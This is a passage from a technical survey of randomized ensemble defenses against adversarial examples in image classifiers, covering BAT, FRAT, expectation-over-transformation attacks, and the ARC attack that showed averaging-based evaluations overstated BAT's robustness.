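BAT gained 13 percentage points of accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, and lost 2 or 3 points on unaltered images. Under C&W, the advantage grew with the perturbation limit; on CIFAR-10, it rose from zero at 0.4 to 18 points at 0.8. C&W can return a perturbation of any size. If one exceeded the limit, even slightly, Pinot and colleagues discarded it and scored the unaltered image.

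Part of the PGD gain on CIFAR-10 came from starting with a network that was more accurate under attack. During adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack peak at different times. The version in the AT row had 0.83 accuracy on unaltered images and 0.42 under attack, while the version used as BAT's h₁ had 0.77 and 0.46. Mixing therefore added 9 points to accuracy under attack, raising it from 0.46 to 0.55. When BAT started from the 0.42 version instead, it gained 10 points and reached 0.52.

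### What the attack on BAT averaged

An attacker can average over the members of an ensemble in more than one way. A network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and the loss is a function of these scores. Write zᵢ(x) for the logits of member i. The attacker can average the logits and then compute one loss,

Loss( Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ(x), y ),

or compute each member's loss and average those,

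Σᵢ αᵢ Loss( zᵢ(x), y ).

The supplement to the BAT paper shows that adaptive PGD used the loss of the average logits, as earlier work on attacking random defenses had advised. Pinot and colleagues noticed that this advice suits a single network with added noise, whose logits stay in a similar range from one run to the next, but that two separately trained networks can produce very different logits for the same image. For some images, averaging the losses instead produced better perturbations. In the C&W attack, they therefore tried both averages and kept whichever perturbation caused the higher expected error. They don't describe doing the same for PGD, which produced the headline result.

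They had several reasons to consider the evaluation strong. Earlier tests of random defenses, including SAP, had estimated the average gradient from samples, and too few samples can give the attack a misleading gradient. With two members and known probabilities, they could compute both the average gradient and the expected accuracy exactly. The attack took 100 steps, five times as many as in training, and they repeated it from three random starting points. Doubling the steps to 200 made no difference, and the loss had settled by the end. With a large enough perturbation limit, accuracy fell to zero, which they took as evidence against gradient masking, where a defense resists attacks only because its gradients mislead the attacker.

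Most of these checks test how well the attack maximizes its chosen loss. Adversarial risk measures the largest total probability of the members that a single perturbation can fool, and the checks can't establish that a perturbation with a high average loss reaches that maximum.

The published numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose an attacker ignored h₂ and simply reused the perturbations that reduce h₁ to 0.46. Even if h₂ got every one of those images right, BAT's accuracy would be

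0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.568.

The adaptive attack, which accounted for both networks, lowered BAT's accuracy only to 0.55. If the attacker could fool h₂ on every image while reducing h₁'s accuracy to 0.46, BAT's accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368, lower than the adversarially trained network's 0.42. BAT's advantage therefore depends on h₂ staying correct under attack, although h₂ was never trained against perturbations aimed at it. Dbouk and Shanbhag later exploited this weakness.

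### Learning the members and their probabilities

BAT trains its two networks one after the other and never changes h₁ in response to h₂. Meunier and colleagues instead tried to optimize the mixture as a whole. For a fixed list of classifiers, they proposed a second algorithm for the probabilities that doesn't assume near-optimal attacks. It replaces the hard maximum over perturbations with a soft one. For each image, the defender samples m points u₁ to uₘ from the allowed ball, computes the mixture's expected loss L(uⱼ) at each, and minimizes the average over images of

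τ · log( (1/m) Σⱼ exp( L(uⱼ)/τ ) ).

As τ approaches zero, the soft maximum approaches the highest loss among the sampled points. For larger τ the function is smooth, so standard methods can find the best probabilities quickly. But the error bound contains the factor exp(B/τ), where B is the largest possible loss. If B is 1 and τ is 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, and the number of samples has to grow with its square. For the image experiments, Meunier and colleagues set τ to 0.001, which makes the bound useless, and replaced the random points with points found by short PGD runs.

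To train the networks as well, Meunier and colleagues alternated between two updates. In the first, the defender attacks a batch of images with the current mixture as the target, then trains one randomly chosen member on the perturbed batch. In the second, the defender adjusts the probabilities with the soft-maximum method. With only one member, this is ordinary adversarial training. Unlike in BAT, every member keeps training against attacks on the whole mixture. Meunier and colleagues call the procedure a heuristic and don't prove that it finds an equilibrium.

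They tested it on CIFAR-10 with up to four smaller networks, ResNet-18s. The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps and five restarts. (Adaptive PGD is different; the term refers to averaging over members.) The attack followed the gradient of the members' average loss, not the loss of their average logits. It used two loss functions, cross-entropy, which is the usual training loss, and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which depends on the gaps between class scores and doesn't change if all scores are multiplied by the same factor.

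The mixtures beat adversarial training by a little more than one percentage point, with no loss on unaltered images. Meunier and colleagues reported the better of two runs for each setup and cautioned that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions. A run with five networks also showed that testing with a weaker attack can lead to choosing the wrong model. Under 20 steps of PGD, the mixture scored highest after 198 epochs, near the end of training. Under the stronger AutoPGD attack, that version scored 45.3%, while the version from epoch 101 scored 47.6%.

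*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* introduced Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), a method with a stronger theoretical basis, in 2023. The attacker in training is also random. It adds a little noise to its PGD steps so that it samples perturbations, favoring those with high loss, instead of always heading for a single maximum. The defender then trains every member on the perturbed images. To shift probability away from members that do badly under attack, it multiplies each member's probability by exp(−η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

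An idealized version of FRAT, with continuous time and a distribution over all possible networks, provably approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of roughly 1/T after time T. The proof doesn't cover the practical version, which uses two to four networks, discrete steps and small batches of data.

### Costs and a common test

Like other randomized ensembles, BAT, FRAT and the mixtures of Meunier and colleagues run only one member per answer, whereas SAP as tested averaged several runs. They take longer to train, however. Meunier and colleagues needed about four times as long as adversarial training for two networks and twelve times as long for four. On CIFAR-10, a FRAT training step took 1.50 seconds with two networks and 3.19 with four, compared with 0.72 for adversarial training. Attacks also need more computation, since averaging exactly over the ensemble requires running every member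 at every step.

The 2023 work also compared the three methods under the same attacks, an adapted AutoPGD with each of the two loss functions. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "both" means the two attacks combined.

| | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, DLR | CIFAR-10, both | CIFAR-100, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| BAT | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
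| Meunier and colleagues, four members | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 24.2 |
| FRAT, four members | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 25.5 |

When the attack's loss function changed from cross-entropy to DLR, BAT went from the best defense, 3.6 points ahead of adversarial training, to the worst, 2.9 points behind it. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* attributes this to BAT's training, which generates its perturbed images with the cross-entropy loss. The one-point gain that Meunier and colleagues had reported on CIFAR-10 didn't reappear, though their method kept a one-point lead on CIFAR-100. FRAT stayed ahead of adversarial training on both datasets, by 1.8 and 2.3 points, far less than the 13 and 14 points first reported for BAT.

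## Attacks that average over the randomness

Randomness can raise a defense's measured robust accuracy without lowering its adversarial risk. If the network changes at random between PGD steps, the gradient changes too, and the attack may miss a perturbation that would fool the network on almost every draw. Since 2018, skeptics have argued that this explains many of the gains reported for randomized defenses, and they have tested the idea with attacks that average over the randomness.

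Most of the defenses they attacked apply random changes to a single network or its input. Each of these is a mixture over a huge number of closely related classifiers, whereas BAT mixes two separately trained networks.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. A rounding step, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. In a very long chain of computations, the gradient can vanish or explode. A randomized defense produces a different gradient on every run, and any one of them may point the wrong way. A defense can have any of these properties without classifying perturbed images more accurately.

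"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers had argued that they resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
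- Attacks without access to the gradient work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.

They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a defense can show none of the five signs and still get its robustness from obfuscation. Pinot and colleagues had checked that BAT's accuracy falls to zero under large enough perturbations, which rules out one of the signs but doesn't prove that their attack was strong.

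### Expectation over transformation

The standard remedy for random gradients, expectation over transformation (EOT), comes from a different problem. Adversarial images often stop working when the camera's angle changes, and *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make images that keep working under a whole range of such changes. An attacker can treat a defense's random choices in the same way. Write r for those choices and f_r for the resulting classifier. The attacker wants to raise the expected loss, and the gradient of an expectation is the expectation of the gradient:

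∇ₓ E_r[ Loss(f_r(x), y) ] = E_r[ ∇ₓ Loss(f_r(x), y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓ Loss(f_rⱼ(x), y).

Combined with PGD, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Draw n independent copies of the defense's randomness, r₁ to rₙ.
2. Run the current perturbed image through each copy and compute the gradient of each loss.
3. Average the n gradients.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with this average, including the projection back into the allowed ball.

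Suppose the true average gradient for one color value is +1, but single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 4. The sign of a single draw is right only 60% of the time. Averaging n draws divides the standard deviation by √n. With 10 draws, it falls to about 1.26, and the sign of the average is right 79% of the time. With 100 draws, it falls to 0.4, and the sign is right 99% of the time.

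Adaptive PGD computes its average exactly instead of sampling, so noise in the gradient can't explain BAT's high score.

### Random resizing and stochastic activation pruning

One of the nine defenses, by Xie and colleagues, rescales each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and then pads it with zeros at random to 331 × 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had tested an attack against a small, fixed set of these combinations. Under that attack, the network's accuracy was 32.8% on the images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack against many more combinations as computationally impossible.

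EOT can estimate the average from a fresh random sample at each step, so it doesn't have to go through all the patterns. According to Athalye and colleagues, the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The attack also made the network output a wrong label chosen in advance for each image. It succeeded every time, even when success required all ten out of ten answers to be wrong.

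EOT also seemed to defeat stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which randomly deletes activations inside a network. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reported that SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

The obfuscated gradients attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) targeted the wrong version of the defense. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that the original defense averages its output over many runs, while Carlini's re-implementation used only one. To keep accuracy on unaltered images at about 83%, the re-implementation had to draw twice as many activations per layer as the SAP paper prescribed, which left less randomness. Against the correct version, with 100 runs averaged, the attack produced the attacker's chosen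 label on fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps.

A simpler attack did better. Dhillon and Carlini made adversarial examples for the same network without pruning and tried them on SAP, and 70% produced the attacker's chosen label. The pruned network evidently behaves much like the original but has a less useful gradient. They then used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense to get its output but computes the gradient through a substitute with a more useful gradient. With the unpruned network as the substitute, SAP's accuracy fell to 0.1%.

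SAP is still broken after the correction, but the explanation changes. A failed EOT attack is weak evidence of robustness because EOT gives the right gradient only in the limit of many samples, and if single gradients are noisy enough, an attacker may never take enough samples.

### What to average, and at which step

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with a test against some adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen recent defenses they studied, using only known techniques. In several cases, the attack used in the defense's original evaluation had handled the randomness badly.

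Mixup Inference makes 15 blends of the input, each 60% input and 40% another randomly chosen image, and averages their logits. Its designers attacked it by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting adversarial examples, which left accuracy at about 57%. But if each run fails because its gradients are noisy, the average of the results is unlikely to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending procedure, with new random images at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The network scored 42.5% without the defense, so the defense added only 1.4 percentage points.

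ME-Net randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers restarted their attack many times but computed each gradient with only one random mask. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 masks, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, while the same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone. Adding ME-Net therefore made adversarial training less effective, probably because the attack used in training was too weak to find the harmful perturbations.

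Averaging doesn't help if the attacker averages the wrong loss. Another of the thirteen defenses adds noise to an image and rejects the image if its logits shift too much. Its designers tried PGD with EOT, which had little success. Ordinary PGD keeps raising the network's confidence in the wrong label, and Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the defense was detecting this abnormal confidence. They instead minimized the distance between the image's logits and those of an ordinary image from another class, using EOT to average over the noise. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the defense detected none of the altered images.

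### Why ordinary PGD often suffices

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that randomness usually doesn't force an attacker to use EOT, contrary to what these results suggest. They began with a defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With a budget of 50 gradient computations, the attack fooled the classifier on every image, whether it used ten steps with five samples each or 50 steps with one sample each.

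They then reran published attacks on five defenses with a single sample per step, changing only settings such as the number and size of the steps. The success rates were between 96.1% and 100%. Against random resizing, 200 gradient computations did as well as the 30,000 in the original EOT attack. (One of the five was SAP, for which they reused the 2018 evaluation code, so that result probably applies to the flawed version.)

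Gao and colleagues' explanation is that many small steps already average over the randomness. In the example above, a single gradient had the right sign 60% of the time. If the true gradient stays about the same, 100 small steps will include about 60 in the right direction and 40 in the wrong one, a net movement of about 20 steps the right way. Taking only one sample per step stops being efficient when the noise is large. Against strong random noise added to ImageNet photographs, 1,000 steps with one sample each produced the attacker's chosen label on 34.8% of images, compared with 40.3% for 100 steps with ten samples each.

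More randomness also causes mistakes on unaltered images, so designers retrain the network on randomly transformed images until the transformations no longer affect its answers. But then the transformations don't affect the attack either. Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for a simple case in which inputs are numbers from two equally common classes. The classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −1 and +1, and the best classifier splits them at 0. The defense adds random noise with an average of 1 before classifying. The table gives the results of their formulas, in percent, for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move each input by 0.5.

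| | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise, with retraining | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Noise, retraining and a vote over many draws | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Noise lowers robust accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. It appears to help in the last column, which is how Gao and colleagues measure robustness, because that column leaves out the new mistakes that noise causes on unaltered inputs. Retraining removes some of these mistakes and some of the apparent gain, and a vote over many draws of the noise restores the original classifier exactly.

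They observed the same trade-off with real images. A defense that combined up to six random transformations offered some protection until they retrained the network on transformed images. Retraining raised the network's accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but the attack then succeeded almost every time.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that random transformations hinder an attacker who can query the defense only a few times or doesn't know which transformations it uses. Athalye and colleagues don't count the extra computation an attack needs as robustness. If two defenses are equally breakable but one takes ten seconds to break and the other takes one, they consider the slower one no more robust.

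### Many transformations at once

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defense, avoids the problem of too little randomness by applying many transformations, such as blurring, cropping and color changes, in random order. Its designers reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defenses. Some of the transformations have no useful gradient, so the designers attacked BaRT using BPDA, with small neural networks trained to approximate the transformations.

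Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack with imitation networks lowered BaRT's accuracy from 88.1% to 52.3%. Using the exact gradient wherever one exists lowered it to 25.2%. Even computing the gradient as if the transformations did nothing worked better than using the imitation networks, lowering accuracy to 36.5%. The imitation networks gave a worse gradient partly because they could move information by only a few pixels, so they couldn't reproduce a crop.

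Sitawarin and colleagues then designed their own version to give this kind of defense its best chance. It uses 33 transformations, whose strengths and probabilities they tuned automatically for robustness, and averages the network's output over several random draws. They attacked it with ordinary EOT, with AutoAttack combined with EOT, and with a new attack. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The last row shows an ordinary network after standard adversarial training.

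| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| EOT | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| New attack | 6.3 | 29.9 |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 37.1 | 45.3 |

The new attack is also a form of EOT, but with less noise in the gradient. It averages the logits over the random draws before computing the loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that tend to agree across draws, and it carries momentum from earlier steps so that a single bad gradient has less influence. All of these changes mattered on Imagenette. Adding only the momentum method to ordinary EOT lowered accuracy to 23%, while using everything except momentum lowered it to 51%.

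Sitawarin and colleagues explain the difference with a standard result on noisy optimization. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T steps is roughly

1/T + σ/√T,

where σ measures the noise in the gradient. Once the second term dominates, reducing the error tenfold takes either 100 times as many steps or a tenth of the noise. Networks aren't convex problems, but the measurements fit the pattern, since the attacks with the least noise in their gradients were also the strongest.

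The defense provides some robustness on CIFAR-10, where its 29.9% accuracy under attack is far above an undefended network's zero. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to 41.3%, still below that of adversarial training alone. On Imagenette the combination reached only 8.7%. The new attack needs more than 1,000 steps to approach its full strength there, but training could use only 50 steps per image.

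### A standard attack suite against a randomized ensemble

AutoAttack, the standard suite for deterministic classifiers, did worse than plain EOT in these tests. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the suite's attacks usually stop once the classifier makes a mistake. Against a random classifier, that mistake may come from one unlucky draw, so the attacker would do better to continue until the perturbation works on most draws.

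Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a more extreme failure with real randomized ensembles. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, using adversarial training with a tiny step size for at most one pass over the data. The front end hardly changed the images but made the gradient almost useless. They then built ensembles of three such models, drawing one at random each time. They attacked these ensembles with AutoAttack's randomized version, which uses EOT, and then with Square, a gradient-free attack from the same suite that tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

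The front end leaves the image almost unchanged, so the adaptive attack uses only the gradient of the classifier behind it. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. The last three ensembles use adversarially trained classifiers, with the perturbation limit used in training.

| Classifiers in the ensemble | No attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
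|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 91 | 70 | 3 |
| ViT, ordinary training | 96 | 74 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

The best RobustBench entry that Boytsov and colleagues used for comparison scored 71.1%. An ensemble with a true robust accuracy of at most 18.2% would have beaten that entry by almost 20 points when measured with AutoAttack. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one, and the only protection against a misleading score is an easily missed warning.

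The front end and the random draw stop different attacks in the suite. A single ResNet-18 with a front end kept 88% accuracy under PGD but only 1% under Square, because Square doesn't use gradients. A random ensemble of three ResNet-18s without front ends kept only 2% under PGD but 76% under Square. Square has to compare the loss before and after each change, and randomly switching models probably makes those comparisons unreliable. With both protections, neither attack works well, although the classifiers behind the front ends remain easy to fool.

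AutoAttack did work when the gradients were good. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. PGD without EOT left them with 64% to 67% accuracy, so Gao and colleagues' finding that ordinary PGD usually suffices doesn't extend to members this varied. AutoAttack lowered the three ensembles to 29%, 42% and 47%. Their members had averaged 30%, 47% and 52% when attacked individually with PGD. A randomized ensemble's true robust accuracy can't be lower than the weighted average of its members', so AutoAttack had lowered these ensembles about as far as possible. Choosing among the three networks at random gave either no protection or too little for a test on 500 images to detect.

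## Why averaging misjudges an ensemble, and the attack that replaced it

In the test by Pinot and colleagues, BAT kept 55% accuracy under an attack that averaged exactly over its two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag argued in 2022 that averaging weakens the attack, because the perturbation with the highest average loss may fool no member of an ensemble even when another perturbation of the same size would fool one. Their attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works through the members one at a time. BAT's accuracy under ARC was lower than that of a single adversarially trained network under ordinary PGD.

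### Attacking a classifier that isn't in the ensemble

The argument is easiest to follow for linear classifiers with two classes. Member i computes a score fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ and returns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. If the attacker averages the members' cross-entropy losses, the gradient of the average is

−y · Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ,

where y is the correct label (+1 or −1), αᵢ is the probability of drawing member i, and λᵢ is the probability that member i assigns to the wrong label.

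The sum in this formula is a weighted mix of the members' weight vectors and could be the weight vector of a single linear classifier, which Dbouk and Shanbhag call the auxiliary classifier. They prove that each step of adaptive PGD against the ensemble is identical to a step of ordinary PGD against an auxiliary classifier, whose weights change between steps as the λᵢ change. But the defender never uses the auxiliary classifier, and a perturbation that works against it may not work against any member of the ensemble.

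They call an attack consistent if, whenever every member labels the input correctly and some allowed perturbation would lower the ensemble's expected accuracy, the attack finds one that does. It doesn't have to find the most damaging one.

Adaptive PGD is not consistent. The proof uses two equally likely members with opposite weight vectors, w and −w, and equal scores at the input. If the attack starts at the input, the gradients cancel and the attack never moves, although a step along w would fool the second member. A random starting point would almost always avoid this failure, because it would make one member's score lower than the other's, and the attack would then keep lowering that score. Adaptive PGD can also fail in a way that no starting point would fix.

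### An example with two classifiers

Suppose the inputs are points in a plane and the two members have weight vectors (0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, 0.866). Both vectors have length 1, so a member's score is the distance from the input to that member's decision boundary. At the input x, both scores are 0.9 and the correct label is +1. The attacker may move x by at most 1 in any direction, and the defender draws each member half the time.

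| Step | First score | Second score | Mean loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.341 | 100% |
| (0, −1) | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.676 | 100% |
| (−0.5, −0.866) | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.629 | 50% |

Starting from x, adaptive PGD moves straight down because the horizontal parts of the two gradients cancel. It ends at (0, −1), where both scores are close to zero but still positive, so neither member makes a mistake. The step (−0.5, −0.866) goes directly against the first member and fools it, but the second member's score is still 0.4, so the mean loss is lower than at (0, −1).

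More steps or restarts wouldn't help, since (0, −1) has the highest mean loss of any point within reach. Turning that step 5 degrees to either side would fool one member but lower the mean loss from 0.676 to 0.675. Bringing both members closer to a mistake raises the mean loss, whereas expected accuracy changes only when a member makes one.

No allowed step fools both members, because their boundaries cross 1.04 from x, just beyond the attack's limit. The true robust accuracy at this input is therefore 50%, but adaptive PGD measures it as 100%.

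In their PGD attack on BAT, Pinot and colleagues averaged the scores before computing the loss. The average score here depends only on the vertical coordinate, so this attack also moves straight down.

### An earlier warning

Before BAT, Perdomo and Singer (2019) had warned in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. They studied a defender who can choose any probabilities over a fixed set of classifiers, and an attacker who wants even the best classifier in the set to do badly. Such an attacker may need to randomize. In the example above, if the attacker always used the step against the first member, a defender who knew this would always use the second member. If the attacker instead flips a coin to choose which member to attack, each member is wrong half the time.

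Perdomo and Singer approximate the attacker's best mixture by simulating many rounds of play on each input. After each round, the defender shifts probability away from the classifiers that the latest perturbation fools. The attacker then picks at random among the perturbations from all rounds. With n classifiers, this strategy comes within δ of the game's value after a number of rounds proportional to ln(n)/δ².

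Against an ensemble with fixed probabilities, an attacker needs only a single best response, which is the perturbation that adaptive PGD tries to find. For linear classifiers, Perdomo and Singer show how to compute it exactly. The members' boundaries divide the space into regions, and each member's label is constant within a region. The attacker finds the point in each region nearest the original input and, among those within the perturbation limit, picks the one where the members that are wrong have the largest total probability. This is practical for a few members, but n members and k classes can produce up to kⁿ regions, or 100,000 for five members and ten classes. If the number of members can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with two classes.

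They therefore also propose a faster method that replaces cross-entropy with the reverse hinge loss,

max( y · fᵢ(x + δ), 0 ),

which is zero once the perturbation fools member i and positive before that. The attacker uses PGD to minimize the weighted sum over the members. For linear classifiers the sum is convex, so PGD can get as close to its minimum as desired. If some allowed perturbation fools every member, the minimum is zero and the attack approaches a best response.

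The guarantee doesn't apply when no perturbation fools all the members, as in the two-classifier example. In that example, the mean reverse hinge loss is 0.034 after the harmless step (0, −1) and 0.2 after the step against the first member, so this method would also choose the harmless step. Perdomo and Singer still report that the method worked well in experiments where no perturbation fooled all the members.

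### How ARC works

ARC never averages the members' losses. For linear classifiers with two classes and a perturbation limit of ε, it works as follows:

1. Order the members from most to least probable, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next member, compute the distance ζ from the input to its decision boundary and the direction g that reaches the boundary soonest.
3. Add β · g to the current perturbation δ, and rescale the result to size ε.
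4. Compute the ensemble's expected accuracy under the new perturbation. Keep the new perturbation if expected accuracy hasn't risen, and otherwise return to the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every member has had a turn.

The number β determines how far the new perturbation turns toward the current member. If the member's boundary is within reach, ARC uses

β = ε/(ε − ζ) · | y·(w·δ)/‖w‖ + ζ | + ρ,

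where ρ is a small positive constant. While the member is still right, the quantity between the vertical bars is its remaining distance to the boundary after the current perturbation. The factor in front grows as ζ approaches ε, because a boundary that is barely within reach leaves little room for any other direction. With this β, the new perturbation is large enough in the right direction to fool the member, whatever the earlier perturbation was.

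In the two-classifier example, ARC first takes the full step against the first member, (−0.5, −0.866), and expected accuracy falls to 50%. For the second member, the remaining distance is 0.4 and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so with ρ = 0.05, β = 4.05. After rescaling, the new step is about (0.33, −0.94), which fools the second member but no longer fools the first. Expected accuracy is still 50%, so ARC keeps the new step. It can't do better because no allowed step fools both members.

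Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers with two classes. If an allowed perturbation fools some member, that member's boundary is less than ε from the input. By the time ARC reaches this member, either ARC has already lowered the expected accuracy or its choice of β makes the member misclassify the input. Expected accuracy can't rise afterward because ARC rejects any perturbation that would raise it.

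Neural networks have curved boundaries and usually more than two classes, so at each step ARC approximates a network's scores as linear functions near the current image. On CIFAR-10, this gives nine approximate boundaries, one between the predicted class and each of the others. ARC estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the size of that gap's gradient, then targets the nearest. It goes through every member of the ensemble this way and repeats the whole procedure many times. Checking every boundary is slow with 100 classes, but checking only four candidates made the attack about 14 times faster on CIFAR-100 without weakening it.

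The consistency proof doesn't cover neural networks, so only experiments support using ARC on them. Any perturbation ARC finds is still valid evidence of an ensemble's weakness.

### BAT's results under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT ensembles using five network architectures and four datasets. They chose the sampling probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under adaptive PGD. These were about 90% for h₁, which was adversarially trained, and 10% for h₂, which was trained on perturbations made for h₁. The table shows robust accuracy in percent at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

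| Dataset and network | AT alone, PGD | BAT, adaptive PGD | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
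| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

BAT was 9 to 15 points ahead of adversarial training under adaptive PGD, but 2 to 6 points behind under ARC. When the perturbation was limited by its Euclidean size instead, BAT led by 1 to 7 points under adaptive PGD and trailed by 3 to 8 under ARC.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to BAT because they use the stronger attack only on the ensembles. In an appendix that tests ARC on h₁ alone, the attack lowers the single ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 42.4%, which shrinks BAT's deficit from 5.0 points to 1.7. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, BAT trails by 0.9 and 1.5 points when ARC is used on both.

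On SVHN the order reverses, with 52.0% for BAT and 49.0% for h₁. But this lead can't be real if the defender draws h₁ 90% of the time. Direct attacks on h₂ always succeeded, which limits the ensemble to about 49% with that weighting, so ARC must have missed some perturbations that would have lowered the ensemble's accuracy.

BAT looked strong because its second network, h₂, resists perturbations made for the first, h₁. The ResNet-20 version of h₂ is 77.6% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and it also correctly labels most images perturbed to fool h₁. But its accuracy is 0% when the attacker targets it directly.

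When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of drawing h₁ in the CIFAR-10 ensemble, accuracy under ARC was highest at a probability of 1. The defender then never uses h₂, so the ensemble is just the adversarially trained network.

### Why the usual checks didn't reveal the problem

A common way to strengthen PGD is to start from several random points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. Against the ResNet-20 ensemble on CIFAR-10, this made adaptive PGD slightly weaker. The ensemble's accuracy was 61.1% under the basic attack, 62.8% with a random start and 63.0% with ten random restarts. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute this to a mismatch between loss and accuracy. More restarts find a perturbation with a higher average loss, but that perturbation may fool members with a smaller total probability of being selected.

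The original tests of BAT used random starting points and five times as many steps as in training, but neither precaution could reveal that the attack maximized the wrong quantity.

Attacking h₁ alone would have cast doubt on the adaptive PGD result. Reusing the perturbations that reduce h₁ to 45.7% accuracy would leave the ensemble with at most 51.1%, 10 points lower than under adaptive PGD, even if h₂ labeled every perturbed image correctly. In the experiments, attacking h₁ alone beat every attack based on averaging when the probability of h₁ was 0.8 or more, and ARC was stronger than all of them.

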